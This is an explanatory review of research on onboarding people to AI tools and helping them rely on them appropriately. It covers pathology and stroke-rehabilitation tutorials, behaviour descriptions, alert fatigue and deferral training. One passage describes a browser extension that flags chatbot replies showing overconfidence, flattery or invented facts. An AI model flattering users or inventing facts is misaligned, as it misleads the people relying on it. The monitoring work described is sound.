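The six-point difference with the AI was statistically significant, and the two-point difference without it was not. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that those who remembered the advice were just better pathologists. It doesn't rule out that they paid more attention to the AI in general, or that they remembered the advice because it had worked for them. The researchers made this comparison after the fact and say it can't establish causation. The case for causation would be stronger if the extra gain came mainly from biopsies on which a pathologist leaned towards group 2 and the AI predicted group 1, but the researchers report accuracy only over all cases.

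Some of the feedback was about trust more than strategy. Many participants thought it important that the model had been tested against the judgement of specialists in urological cancers, and one said they might otherwise have been more inclined to ignore the model. Knowing about this testing may be a good reason to trust the model more overall, but it doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones, so in Lee and See's terms it affects the level of trust but not its resolution.

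Most discouragingly, eight of the 17 participants did not mention the main piece of advice, despite the weekly summaries. One participant found the material hard to absorb without seeing how the tools were used, and others found it helpful to bookmark the summary. Teams should probably assume that users will remember one or two points from a slide deck, and choose those points accordingly.

One team's account of its own work shows that writing onboarding materials can reveal missing measurements and lead to changes in a model, but not how often this happens or what the team would have done otherwise. The engineers wanted the subtype labels to improve the model, for example, so the team might well have obtained them anyway. The advice about grade groups is a better example of what the materials added, because the engineers had run the comparison to measure the model, and it became guidance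 only because of the pathologists' questions. Google also had in-house designers and access to pathologists, which many developers lack.

### What therapists made of a tutorial

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, tried similar ideas in stroke rehabilitation. Their AI assesses whether a patient doing exercises reaches the full range of motion, moves smoothly, and compensates for a weak arm by moving the shoulder or trunk. The researchers wrote a tutorial covering the AI's purpose, data, performance and explanations, and discussed it in interviews of 60 to 80 minutes with four students and 12 health professionals, ten of whom were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation.

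After the part of the tutorial on how the AI works, participants saw a new patient's measurements and guessed the AI's three judgements. Three people got all of them right, nine got two, two got one and two got none. Overall, 29 of the 48 guesses (60%) were correct. Each judgement had only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. One patient is far too little to measure anyone's understanding, but the result suggests that people can follow a tutorial in general terms without being able to predict what the AI will do. Participants with more experience with technology did not guess better.

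The performance figures caused more trouble. The tutorial reported F1-scores of 82% for range of motion, 79% for smoothness and 77% for compensation. An F1-score combines precision $P$, the share of the AI's alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real problems that it catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Most participants couldn't say what score would be good enough. Those who named a figure mostly chose one between 80% and 90%, though one said they didn't know whether that was possible. Another said 70–80% might be enough if a therapist made the final assessment, but an AI working alone should reach at least 95%.

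Their difficulty is reasonable, because an F1-score doesn't show how an AI's errors are split between missed problems and false alarms, which a therapist would want to know. An AI with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1-score of 80%, and a therapist using it would have to double-check its alarms and watch for problems it missed. An AI that catches every problem but is wrong in a third of its alarms has the same score, but she would only have to double-check its alarms.

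Participants asked for comparisons they could interpret, such as how often two therapists agree with each other. They also asked how the AI performs on difficult or borderline cases, how much time it saves, and whether therapists decide better with it than without it. Several wanted a trial period, since that was how they had come to trust their colleagues. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model card, the standard document in which developers report a model's purpose, test results and limits, isn't enough to onboard health professionals.

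These requests are similar to those of the pathologists in *Hello AI*, so they are less likely to be unique to one speciality or company. But the researchers didn't measure whether the tutorial changed any decisions, and people are not always right about which information will help them.

### Developers writing on their own

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers write the materials themselves with clear instructions. They ran two experiments with 194 participants on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, 63% of whom had done internships, research or other work as data scientists.

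The task took about eight hours. Participants received a working model for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to write general documentation, such as a handbook, and an explanation of an individual result, such as a printed handout. They had already attended 160 minutes of lectures and an 80-minute lab on explaining AI. These sessions mostly covered technical tools but briefly addressed how readers' needs differ, using *Hello AI* as the example.

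All participants also received a policy to follow, worded like official guidance on informing users. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 124 people one of six versions. Each version was either one sentence or a detailed list of requirements, with one of two stated purposes (helping people work with the AI or preserving their dignity) or none. Participants assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, all 70 participants received the detailed version, knew that the handbook was for nurses or volunteers and the handout for patients, and lost marks if they didn't comply.

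The wording and purpose of the policy made little difference. Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but only 47% of participants gave users a way to report misuse or harm, and 20% told patients what personal data the device had used. The second experiment took place in a different semester and specified the readers, so grading may not explain all of the improvement. However, the researchers point out that compliance didn't rise on a requirement they had dropped from the second policy.

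Compliance also did little to improve quality. The researchers judged 88% of all the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to anyone without machine learning expertise. Participants wrote about "kappa" and "confusion matrices", and almost half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye without saying what the highlighting meant. About two-thirds failed to connect the explanation with how people would use the device. In their handbooks, some participants reported the model's accuracy for different groups of patients, which could have been the basis of a behaviour description, but they never told nurses to take more care with the groups on whom the model did badly.

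Not a single solution met every requirement of the policy. Only four individual explanations passed the test for an eighth-grade reading level, but this is less damning than it sounds. The test was the Flesch-Kincaid formula,

$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59,$$

which penalises long words whether or not the reader knows them. The researchers praise one handout for telling the patient plainly that the scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, what that is, and that he or she should urgently see a specialist. Its summary has 41 words, 74 syllables and three sentences, which gives a grade level of about 11. A patient who has the disease needs to learn its name, however many syllables that takes.

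The other judgements are more worrying, though they came from the researchers, not from nurses or patients. The researchers had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, and they acknowledge that their background may have made them harsher critics than ordinary users. The participants were students with no nurse or patient to consult, whereas developers at a medical company might have one. So the experiments show that early-career developers working alone mostly write for people like themselves, even with a written policy. They don't show how much talking to a nurse would have helped.

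### A procedure for writing the materials

Together, these studies suggest a way of working, but the evidence is much stronger for some parts of it than for others. None of them compared materials that developers and professionals wrote together against materials that developers wrote alone.

| Step | Who leads | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users which decisions are hard, which errors are costly and what they want to know first | Designer, with professionals | Two interview studies show what users ask for. Neither tested whether the answers improve decisions. |
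| Draft the materials early, with gaps where information is missing | Whole team | Reported practice. Cai and colleagues recommend it after starting late and having to redo work. |
| Measure the model and unassisted users on the same kinds of case | Developers, with professionals labelling the cases | Reported practice, in one project. |
| Collect the model's inputs and odd mistakes from everyone who built it | Designer, with developers | Reported practice. The researchers tried the reworded questions on one other team. |
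| Turn the main result into advice that starts from the user's own judgement | Designer and professionals | Tested only by an after-the-fact comparison of 17 pathologists. |
| Check the draft with people who resemble its readers | Designer | Recommended practice. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues show that developers judge their own drafts badly, but not that this check fixes them. |
| Change the model or its labels where the draft reveals a problem, then measure again | Developers | Reported practice, in one project. |

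A team without a designer can still do most of this, because what matters most is that somebody other than the developers asks the questions and reads the answers. If time is short, I would drop the check with readers last. Google PAIR's *Mental models*, a worksheet for product teams, sets aside about an hour for drafting an onboarding message and testing whether users understand it. An hour with a few nurses would be enough to discover that they don't know what "kappa" means. Showing them some new cases and asking what they expect the AI to do, as Lee and colleagues did, would be even better, because people can find a text clear and still guess wrong.

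## Showing behaviour descriptions while people decide

Users may forget much of what they read in onboarding materials, as some of Google's pathologists seem to have done. To avoid relying on memory, developers can show the description on the screen next to the prediction. For example, a doctor would see the classifier's recommendation for a young patient with low blood pressure and, below it, a warning that the classifier often errs on such patients.

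Some users want to know how a system's accuracy varies by situation. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how to explain AI to non-specialists, a few participants found a single accuracy figure for the whole system too general to help with a particular case. One participant, considering a self-driving car, valued separate figures for different road and weather conditions because they showed how confident to be on rainy days.

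### Wording a description

Cabrera and colleagues propose that behaviour descriptions should be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide whether to overrule the AI and what to answer instead. A simple one is short and easy to remember. A significant one covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. These invented wordings show the difference each principle makes:

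| Principle | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | "The model is less reliable on reviews with many exclamation marks." | "On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the model is wrong four times out of five. The opposite answer is usually right." |
| Simple | "Sensitivity falls to 0.61 for patients aged 18–39 with systolic pressure below 100, except after surgery." | "Often wrong about patients under 40 with low blood pressure." |
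| Significant | "Slightly less accurate on X-rays from the older scanner." | "May miss a collapsed lung if the patient has no chest drain." |

The principles can conflict. The simpler warning about blood pressure omits the exception for surgical patients, so a doctor who follows it will sometimes overrule the classifier when it is reliable. The warning also omits how often the classifier is wrong, which she needs to know to weigh its prediction against her own judgement.

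The advice to keep descriptions simple is based partly on the Marvin game, in which people learned simple error patterns more easily. Cabrera and colleagues also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people given more detail about a model became worse at spotting its errors. The advice to describe only significant behaviour comes from research on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings that appear too often. Cabrera and colleagues followed the principles in their own experiment, but did not compare their descriptions with ones that broke the principles.

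### The experiment with 225 crowd workers

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 25 people in each combination. The tasks were judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, and identifying birds from ten species. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answer to each case, and some saw the AI's answer plus behaviour descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases.

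The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could fix how many of its answers were wrong and where:

| Cases | AI's correct answers | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 19 of 20 (95%) | All kinds | All kinds | All kinds |
| Weak group 1 | 2 of 5 (40%) | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| Weak group 2 | 1 of 5 (20%) | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

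Participants in the third condition saw a description on each of the ten cases from the weak groups and nothing extra on the other 20. Each description gave either the model's accuracy, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", or how often the model confused two classes. The researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%.

Both groups of participants who had the AI heard beforehand that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases they saw (73.3%). The researchers explain that a session in which the AI was actually 90% accurate would have been too long. If its accuracy on each type of case had stayed the same, the types it was weak on could have made up only about 8% of cases, and participants would have had to judge about 130 cases to see ten of them.

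Cabrera and colleagues argue that this mismatch shouldn't affect their comparisons because it was the same in both conditions with the AI, but it could still have affected those conditions differently. Someone without descriptions who notices that the AI errs far more than one time in ten has reason to doubt all its answers, while someone with descriptions can attribute most of the errors to the weak groups, which contained seven of the eight errors. The descriptions may therefore have helped more than they would have if the stated accuracy had been true.

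The results varied by task. Each percentage-point difference in the table is the midpoint of the confidence interval that the researchers report.

| Task | All 30 cases | Main group | Weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | With descriptions, 14 points better than working alone | Better than working alone, by 13.5 points with the AI only and 20.5 with descriptions | No significant differences |
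| Satellite images | No significant differences | Better than working alone, by 4.5 points with the AI only and 5.5 with descriptions | No significant differences |
| Birds | With descriptions, 8 points better than working alone | Better than working alone, both with the AI only and with descriptions | Woodpeckers: worse with the AI only than in either other condition. Wrens: no significant differences |

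For a developer who has already deployed an AI, the relevant comparison is between people using it with descriptions and people using it without them. The overall difference between these groups wasn't statistically significant in any of the three tasks. In the review and bird tasks, only the people with descriptions significantly outperformed people working alone. This doesn't establish that the descriptions helped, because the two groups using the AI could have had similar scores even if only one group's advantage over people working alone reached significance.

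It also doesn't show that the descriptions failed. The 14-point difference on the reviews has an interval of plus or minus 8 points. A study with groups this small would usually fail to detect a true gain of five points over the AI alone, which many developers would be glad to have.

On the birds, people with descriptions were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone, so they achieved complementarity. On the reviews, all three groups were less accurate than the AI. People working alone got 56% right, so those with descriptions got about 70%, slightly less than if they had accepted every AI answer.

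On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate on their own, and Cabrera and colleagues think the much weaker AI had little to add because of this. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports a similar pattern in Stall Catchers, an online game in which people look for blocked blood vessels in mouse brains. Players with little skill improved with an AI's recommendations but never reached its accuracy. Highly skilled players remained much more accurate than the AI and did not improve with its recommendations.

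### Correcting flagged errors and trusting the rest

Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to help people correct the AI's errors on the flagged cases. The evidence for this is clear in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers, where the AI's wrong answers misled people who had no warning. On the satellite images, people without descriptions could already see that the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that people judging the reviews knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it.

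Descriptions also seemed to raise accuracy in an unexpected way, by leading people to rely more on the AI in cases that no description covered, where it was nearly always right. The researchers' explanation is that knowing where the AI tends to fail makes it look more dependable everywhere else. A doctor who knows that her classifier struggles with young patients with low blood pressure has less reason to worry about a bad recommendation for a 70-year-old.

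On the reviews, this second route accounts for nearly all of the improvement over working alone. The main group makes up 20 of the 30 cases, so its 20.5-point gain contributes about 13.7 points to the overall gain of 14. But people who had the AI without descriptions also did better on the main group than people working alone. The descriptions added only about 7 points to that gain on the reviews and 1 point on the satellite images. The intervals for the reviews are about 10 points either way, so the 7 points could be due to chance.

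People also took time to learn to use the descriptions. Accuracy among those who had them rose by about 0.6 points per case on the reviews and 0.3 on the birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over the whole session. They were ahead of the people who had only the AI from the start on the birds, but began level with them on the reviews and pulled ahead later. The researchers had made no predictions about learning, so these results need confirming, but they suggest that even a one-line description can take practice to use.

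The researchers had also expected descriptions to improve people's ratings of trust and helpfulness, but found no significant difference. Nearly everyone in both groups rated the AI favourably, which left little room for a rise. Ratings didn't fall significantly either, which may be the more useful finding because the descriptions covered only the AI's weaknesses. This is some reassurance for developers who worry that admitting weaknesses will put users off.

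### Why people fell short of what was possible

The switching formula gives a benchmark for how well participants could have done. Suppose they followed the AI on the main group, which gives 19 correct answers, and ignored it on the ten flagged cases. If their own accuracy on those cases was $h$, their overall accuracy would be

$$\frac{19+10h}{30}.$$

On the satellite images, $h$ is about 0.9, so this comes to 93%. Even if people had used the descriptions ideally, they would have gained only about three points over working alone, which an experiment of this size could hardly have detected.

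People working alone were 56% accurate on the reviews, and the benchmark there is 82%, assuming the flagged reviews were no harder for people than the others. Reversing the AI's answers on the flagged reviews would have been even more accurate, because the AI was wrong on seven of the ten.

| Strategy on the reviews | Correct answers out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 16.8 | 56% |
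| What people with descriptions achieved | about 21 | about 70% |
| Always follow the AI | 22 | 73.3% |
| Follow it on the main group, ignore it on flagged reviews | 24.6 | 82% |
| Follow it on the main group, reverse it on flagged reviews | 26 | 86.7% |

Cabrera and colleagues attribute the disappointing result on the flagged reviews to descriptions that weren't actionable enough. This explanation seems right but incomplete. A figure of 20% leaves readers to work out for themselves that they should choose the opposite answer, when the description could have told them to.

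But that would have given them only about 1.4 more correct answers than relying on their own judgement. The larger loss, of about 3.6 answers, seems to have come from the reviews without descriptions. If people working alone were also 56% accurate on the main group, those with descriptions were about 77% accurate there, or right on 15 of 20. The AI was right on 19, so they must have overruled it on several reviews when it was correct.

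They had little reason to do so, since they were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews and believed the AI was 90% accurate. They were probably overconfident, like the people in the experiment that Lee and See report, since most people presumably think they can recognise a fake review.

Low effort is another possible explanation, because the researchers paid workers a flat $2 for 15 minutes' work, with no bonus for accuracy. But they point out that people working alone did no worse than those in an earlier study of the same task, who scored 51% and were offered a bonus. This suggests that workers took the reviews seriously, but not necessarily that they read the descriptions carefully.

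The easiest improvement would be to tell people about the unflagged cases too. Before starting, they could read: "On reviews without a warning, the model is right 19 times out of 20. People working alone are right about 11 times out of 20." The experiment did not test such a message, but the message would address what seems to have been the bigger mistake.

### Tests with a real model

Researchers can choose where a mock AI makes errors, but a real model's subgroups are messier, and some errors fall outside them. The closest later study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), used a model that predicts from census data whether a Californian earns more than $80,000. To find groups of people for whom the model did well or badly, the researchers trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no questions, to distinguish its correct predictions from its mistakes. The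 tree was only 66% accurate.

They then recruited 272 people online, who did ten practice cases followed by 40 that counted towards a bonus. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on 80% of them, and told participants after each decision whether it was correct. One group saw the model's "accuracy for similar individuals" on every case, along with its overall accuracy.

| What participants saw | Average score |
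|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after being told that the model was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the model's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. The group figure was associated with a gain of 2.5 points over the prediction alone, but the standard error is roughly 1.7 points, so the gain isn't significant either. As in the crowd-worker experiment, the clear improvement is over having no AI.

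People who saw the model's accuracy for similar individuals had about 2.2 times the odds of accepting a correct prediction, compared with people who saw only predictions. This is better evidence for the second route than anything in the earlier experiment, because both groups had the same AI. When participants were told only that the model was 80% accurate, their odds of accepting its answer rose by about a third whether it was right or wrong, although the rise for wrong answers was not significant. In Lee and See's terms, the single figure raised the level of trust without improving its resolution.

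People also followed misleading figures. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that four came with a figure below 80%, which fairly warned of a possible error, and four with a figure above it. Low figures cut participants' odds of accepting the wrong answer by about half, while high figures nearly doubled them. Across all eight predictions, these effects roughly cancelled out.

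How much a real description helps will therefore depend on how many of the model's errors fall in the groups it warns about. In the mock-up, seven out of eight did. Developers using an automatic search should expect considerably fewer, and each unflagged error becomes a little more dangerous because users are more likely to accept it.

Participants in Behzad and colleagues' study couldn't see what made the individuals "similar", so a figure such as "accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" is only partly a behaviour description. Someone who learns that the model errs on short reviews can apply that to the next short review without help, but someone shown this figure needs a new one for the next case. As with the crowd workers, participants' opinions of the AI did not differ significantly between groups.

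This study also raises the question of whether descriptions are worth the effort when a model can report its confidence in each prediction, which requires no search for subgroups. Cabrera and colleagues did not include a condition with confidence figures. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an experiment with 1,626 people, found that explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of people who already saw the AI's confidence, so confidence figures are a demanding standard. A description should have the advantage where a model is confidently wrong about a whole subgroup, as it might be about woodpeckers, because the confidence figure would make decisions worse there.

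### Professional users

The crowd workers had little expertise in their tasks and little at stake. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that doctors or lawyers might notice an AI's failures more often and pay less attention to descriptions. They also suggest that people may act more cautiously when mistakes have serious consequences.

Research on AI advice without behaviour descriptions gives some support to the idea that professionals react differently from crowd workers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers were shown an AI's suggestions while making judgements about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 20.6% of the cases where the label was correct, compared with 13.4% for crowd workers. If professionals tend to reject good advice, they have more to gain from learning where an AI is dependable, but they may reject that information too.

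Among clinicians, the effect of behaviour descriptions is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a system displays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Feedback on the system's performance was one influence, along with explanations, confidence signals and agreement with clinical reasoning. It is an open question whether a radiologist would make better decisions if the mammogram model's prediction came with a line about how the model performs on dense breast tissue.

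### When and how often to show a description

A developer can show a description during training, for the first few uses, on every case in the subgroup or only on extreme cases. The developer can also show a performance figure on every case, as Behzad and colleagues did. Neither experiment compared different timings. On the satellite images, people with descriptions started well ahead of people working alone and finished at about the same level, which suggests that a description could sometimes be removed once users have learned the pattern. On the reviews, people with descriptions were still improving, so removing the descriptions early would probably have been a mistake.

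The main argument against showing descriptions all the time is alert fatigue. It has long been a problem in medicine, where prescribing software warns of allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, doctors at two large hospitals overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The review adds that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors less responsive to other types. If so, describing a trivial weakness can make users less attentive to the description of a serious one.

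People may ignore alerts because they get too many at once, or because they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. These two causes call for different remedies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. These clinicians had received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and typically accepted about a fifth of them.

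The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per appointment, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity may therefore matter in some settings.

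Taken at face value, the 30% figure implies that adding reminders can reduce the total number accepted. If a clinician would accept a single reminder with probability $a$, then with $n$ reminders she accepts $n \times a \times 0.7^{n-1}$ on average. That is $1.4a$ for two, $1.47a$ for three and $1.37a$ for four, so adding a fourth reminder lowers the expected total. The figure comes from comparing clinicians whose patients differ, so the exact peak is unreliable. Accepting a reminder is also not always right, and a line of text beside a prediction is less intrusive than a pop-up. Still, the figure is a good reason to show only one description per case when several apply.

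The share of warnings that are justified also matters. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 83% of them false. Analysts rationally learn to ignore kinds of alert that usually have a harmless explanation. Even an accurate behaviour description can have the same problem. If users see a warning on every case in a subgroup where the AI is wrong 20% of the time, four in five warnings will precede a correct answer. That subgroup may well deserve a mention in training, but warning users on every case would teach them to ignore the warning.

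Hospitals can reverse some of the damage by being more selective about which alerts they show. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant. After a redesign with stricter criteria, the number of alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted more of them.

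*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AIs answering questions together, recommends showing a running record of where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject, instead of only a fixed summary beforehand. That would keep the information current, but there is little evidence that it helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a chart of the AI's past performance did not help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

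Timing is harder with chatbots because their conversations don't divide neatly into subgroups. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried flagging individual replies instead. Their browser extension uses a second language model to check each exchange for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts, then places a small label under the reply. Users can click the label to see the problem and the words that triggered it, and can lower the extension's sensitivity or pause it. The researchers made the warnings specific and unobtrusive partly to prevent fatigue.

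In a two-week trial, 45 frequent chatbot users found the labels useful and not very disruptive, and nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms. Yet Elangovan and colleagues found that this awareness did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in how people used the chatbots. The crowd workers, by contrast, did not change what they said about the AI but showed some signs of using it differently. This may be because they had to choose an answer straight after reading a warning, whereas chatbot users can read one, agree with it and carry on as before.

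## Onboarding that teaches when to use the AI's answer

In onboarding, people practise acting on what they learn about an AI. The doctor from the start of the report will review the cases of perhaps ten past patients in training and see thousands of new patients afterwards, so the designer has to choose those ten cases well and help her draw the right general lesson from each.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) turned this choice into a mathematical problem. Drawing on research in cognitive science, they assume that a person who meets a new case recalls similar cases from training and does what would have worked there, or falls back on old habits if she recalls nothing similar enough.

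### Choosing the examples

In this framework, each training example consists of a case, the better action (use the AI's answer or don't) and a radius, which sets how similar another case must be for the same lesson to apply. The lesson covers almost no other cases if the radius is too small, and includes cases where the advice is wrong if it is too large.

To choose the examples, the developer needs past cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person and the AI each get such cases wrong. An algorithm then simulates a person with no training. It tries every case with every possible radius and keeps the combination that would prevent the most errors. It then assumes the simulated person has learned that lesson and repeats the search for the next one.

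Picking the best next example each time doesn't always produce the best set, but it can't go too badly wrong. If $L(\emptyset)$ is the total loss without training, $L(D_m)$ the loss after training on the chosen set and $L(D^*)$ the loss after training on the best possible set of that size, then

$$L(\emptyset)-L(D_m)\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\bigl(L(\emptyset)-L(D^*)\bigr).$$

$1-1/e$ is about 0.63, so if the best nine examples would prevent 100 errors, the chosen nine will prevent at least 63. The guarantee holds only if every case within a lesson's radius has the same best action and the learner applies each lesson exactly as far as the designer intended, as simulated learners do. In one simulation with an image classifier, four examples raised the learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, when the highest possible was 97.9%.

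Real people need more help to generalise. In the training that Mozannar and colleagues designed, the learner first answers a question herself or hands it to the AI, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and what she should have done. Next she sees two more questions, one just inside the lesson's radius and one just outside it, with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted. MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* gives the example of a question about plants, then one about fruit that the AI gets wrong and one about geology that it gets right. Finally, the learner writes down a rule, such as that the AI is bad at questions about plants. Her rules stay on the screen when she starts using the AI for real.

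### People who knew the rule and didn't follow it

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers had wanted to find areas of weakness in a real model, but the high-scoring model they analysed had only a few small ones. They therefore built a mock AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, which let them check whether people had learned the correct lessons. The result with the real model also shows that a good model may not have many clear weaknesses to teach.

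One group of 50 people did the full training on nine questions, each from a different topic. A second group did a simpler version, with examples chosen by an older method and no contrasting questions. Both groups then answered 15 test questions and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer first. The AI would get seven of the 15 right. A third group had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

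The scores measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, so partly correct answers earn some credit.

| Group | All questions | Answered by the person | Handed to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training (50) | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| – wrote accurate rules (25) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| – did not (25) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Simpler training (50) | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
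| No training, AI's answer visible (50) | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, people with the full training did about as well as untrained people who could see the AI's answers. The researchers count this as a success because seeing an answer is an advantage. But the experiment didn't include untrained people who couldn't see the answers, so it can't show how much the training added.

The full training taught more people where the AI fails. Of the 50 people who took it, 25 wrote rules that named the right topics, compared with 14 of the 50 in the simpler training, a significant difference. Another 14 people in the full training wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as that the AI was bad at comparing release dates when its real weakness was films. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

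The people who wrote accurate rules scored nine points higher than those who did not. Most of this advantage came from the questions they answered themselves, where they were 13 points ahead, compared with about three on the questions they handed to the AI. They may have been better readers, which would explain both their accurate rules and their higher scores, so the gap does not show that learning the rules made them better at using the AI.

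More worryingly, people with accurate rules were hardly better than chance at choosing which questions to hand over to the AI, even though they had written the rules down and could see them on the screen. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so people choosing at random would score about 47% on the questions they handed over. People with accurate rules scored 53%, with a margin of error of about seven points. If they had handed over exactly the seven questions the AI could answer, and scored only 50% on the other eight, their overall score would have been about 73%.

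According to MIT News, the researchers were puzzled by this too. One possible explanation is that a rule about a topic is harder to apply than to write, since a passage about an actor who went into politics could fall under two rules with opposite advice. Users may also have wanted to save effort, because answering a question meant reading two paragraphs, while handing it to the AI took one click. Either way, users who can predict an AI's failures may still rely on it inappropriately, even when they have just shown in writing that they can predict them.

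### Finding regions where people should change their habits

Half the learners had failed to work out the rules themselves, so the next version supplied them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system that finds groups of cases where people use an AI badly, describes each group in words and builds a lesson around it.

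It starts with two kinds of data about people. Some participants judge cases without the AI, which gives a human answer $h_i$ for each case $i$. Participants also judge cases with the AI but without any training, and the researchers record whether they press a "use AI" button. This second measure, $r_{0i}$, represents their prior reliance, meaning the habits that training is supposed to correct. Given the right answer $y_i$ and the AI's answer $\hat y_i$, the best action for each case is

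$$r_i^*=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{use the AI}) & \text{if } l(y_i,h_i)>l(y_i,\hat y_i),\\ 0\ (\text{ignore it}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $l$ is the loss, which can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When the person and the AI are both right or both wrong, the formula labels the case "ignore".

A separate model then converts each case into an embedding, as Domino does, and the algorithm looks for regions where a change of habit would prevent errors. For a region $N$, the gain from replacing people's prior habits $R_0$ with new advice $\hat R$ is

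$$G(N,\hat R,R_0)=\sum_{i\in N}\Bigl[l\bigl(y_i,H_{R_0}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)-l\bigl(y_i,H_{\hat R}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $x_i$ is the case, $a_i$ is what the AI displays about it, and $H_R$ is the decision of a person who follows policy $R$. If each error has a loss of 1, the gain is the number of errors avoided.

Suppose a model that looks for traffic lights is wrong on 40 of 100 photographs of highways at night. Untrained users, who sometimes accept its answer, make 30 errors on these photographs, but they would make only 20 if they ignored it. Teaching them to ignore the model in this region could therefore prevent 10 errors, so the region deserves a lesson. If users already ignored the model there, the gain would be zero and the lesson would waste their time, although a search for the model's errors would still flag the region. Choosing lessons by their gain is an important improvement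 on looking only for a model's weaknesses, and it also works for regions where the model is good and people don't trust it enough.

A case belongs to a region if

$$\bigl\lVert w\circ\bigl((e_i,a_i)-c\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2<\gamma,$$

where $e_i$ is its embedding, $c$ is the centre of the region and $\gamma$ is its radius. The weights $w$ multiply each dimension separately (the symbol $\circ$), so that a region can be strict about time of day, say, and lenient about weather. Because the AI's output $a_i$ is included, a region can also depend on what the AI predicted.

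Mozannar and colleagues add three requirements so that each region makes a reasonable lesson:

- *Size*: the region must contain at least a fraction $\beta_l$ of all $n$ cases and at most a fraction $\beta_u$, so $\beta_l n\le |N|\le \beta_u n$.
- *Agreement*: at least a fraction $\alpha$ of its cases must have the same best action $r_i^*$.
- *Usefulness*: the gain must be at least $\delta$.

In one set of tests, the researchers set the size limits at 1% and 20%, the agreement at 80% and the minimum gain at 2. The algorithm finds the best "use the AI" region and the best "ignore it" region, keeps the one with the higher gain, then searches again, assuming users have already learned the first lesson. If a case falls into several regions, the majority advice applies. If it falls into none, the algorithm assumes users will do what they did before.

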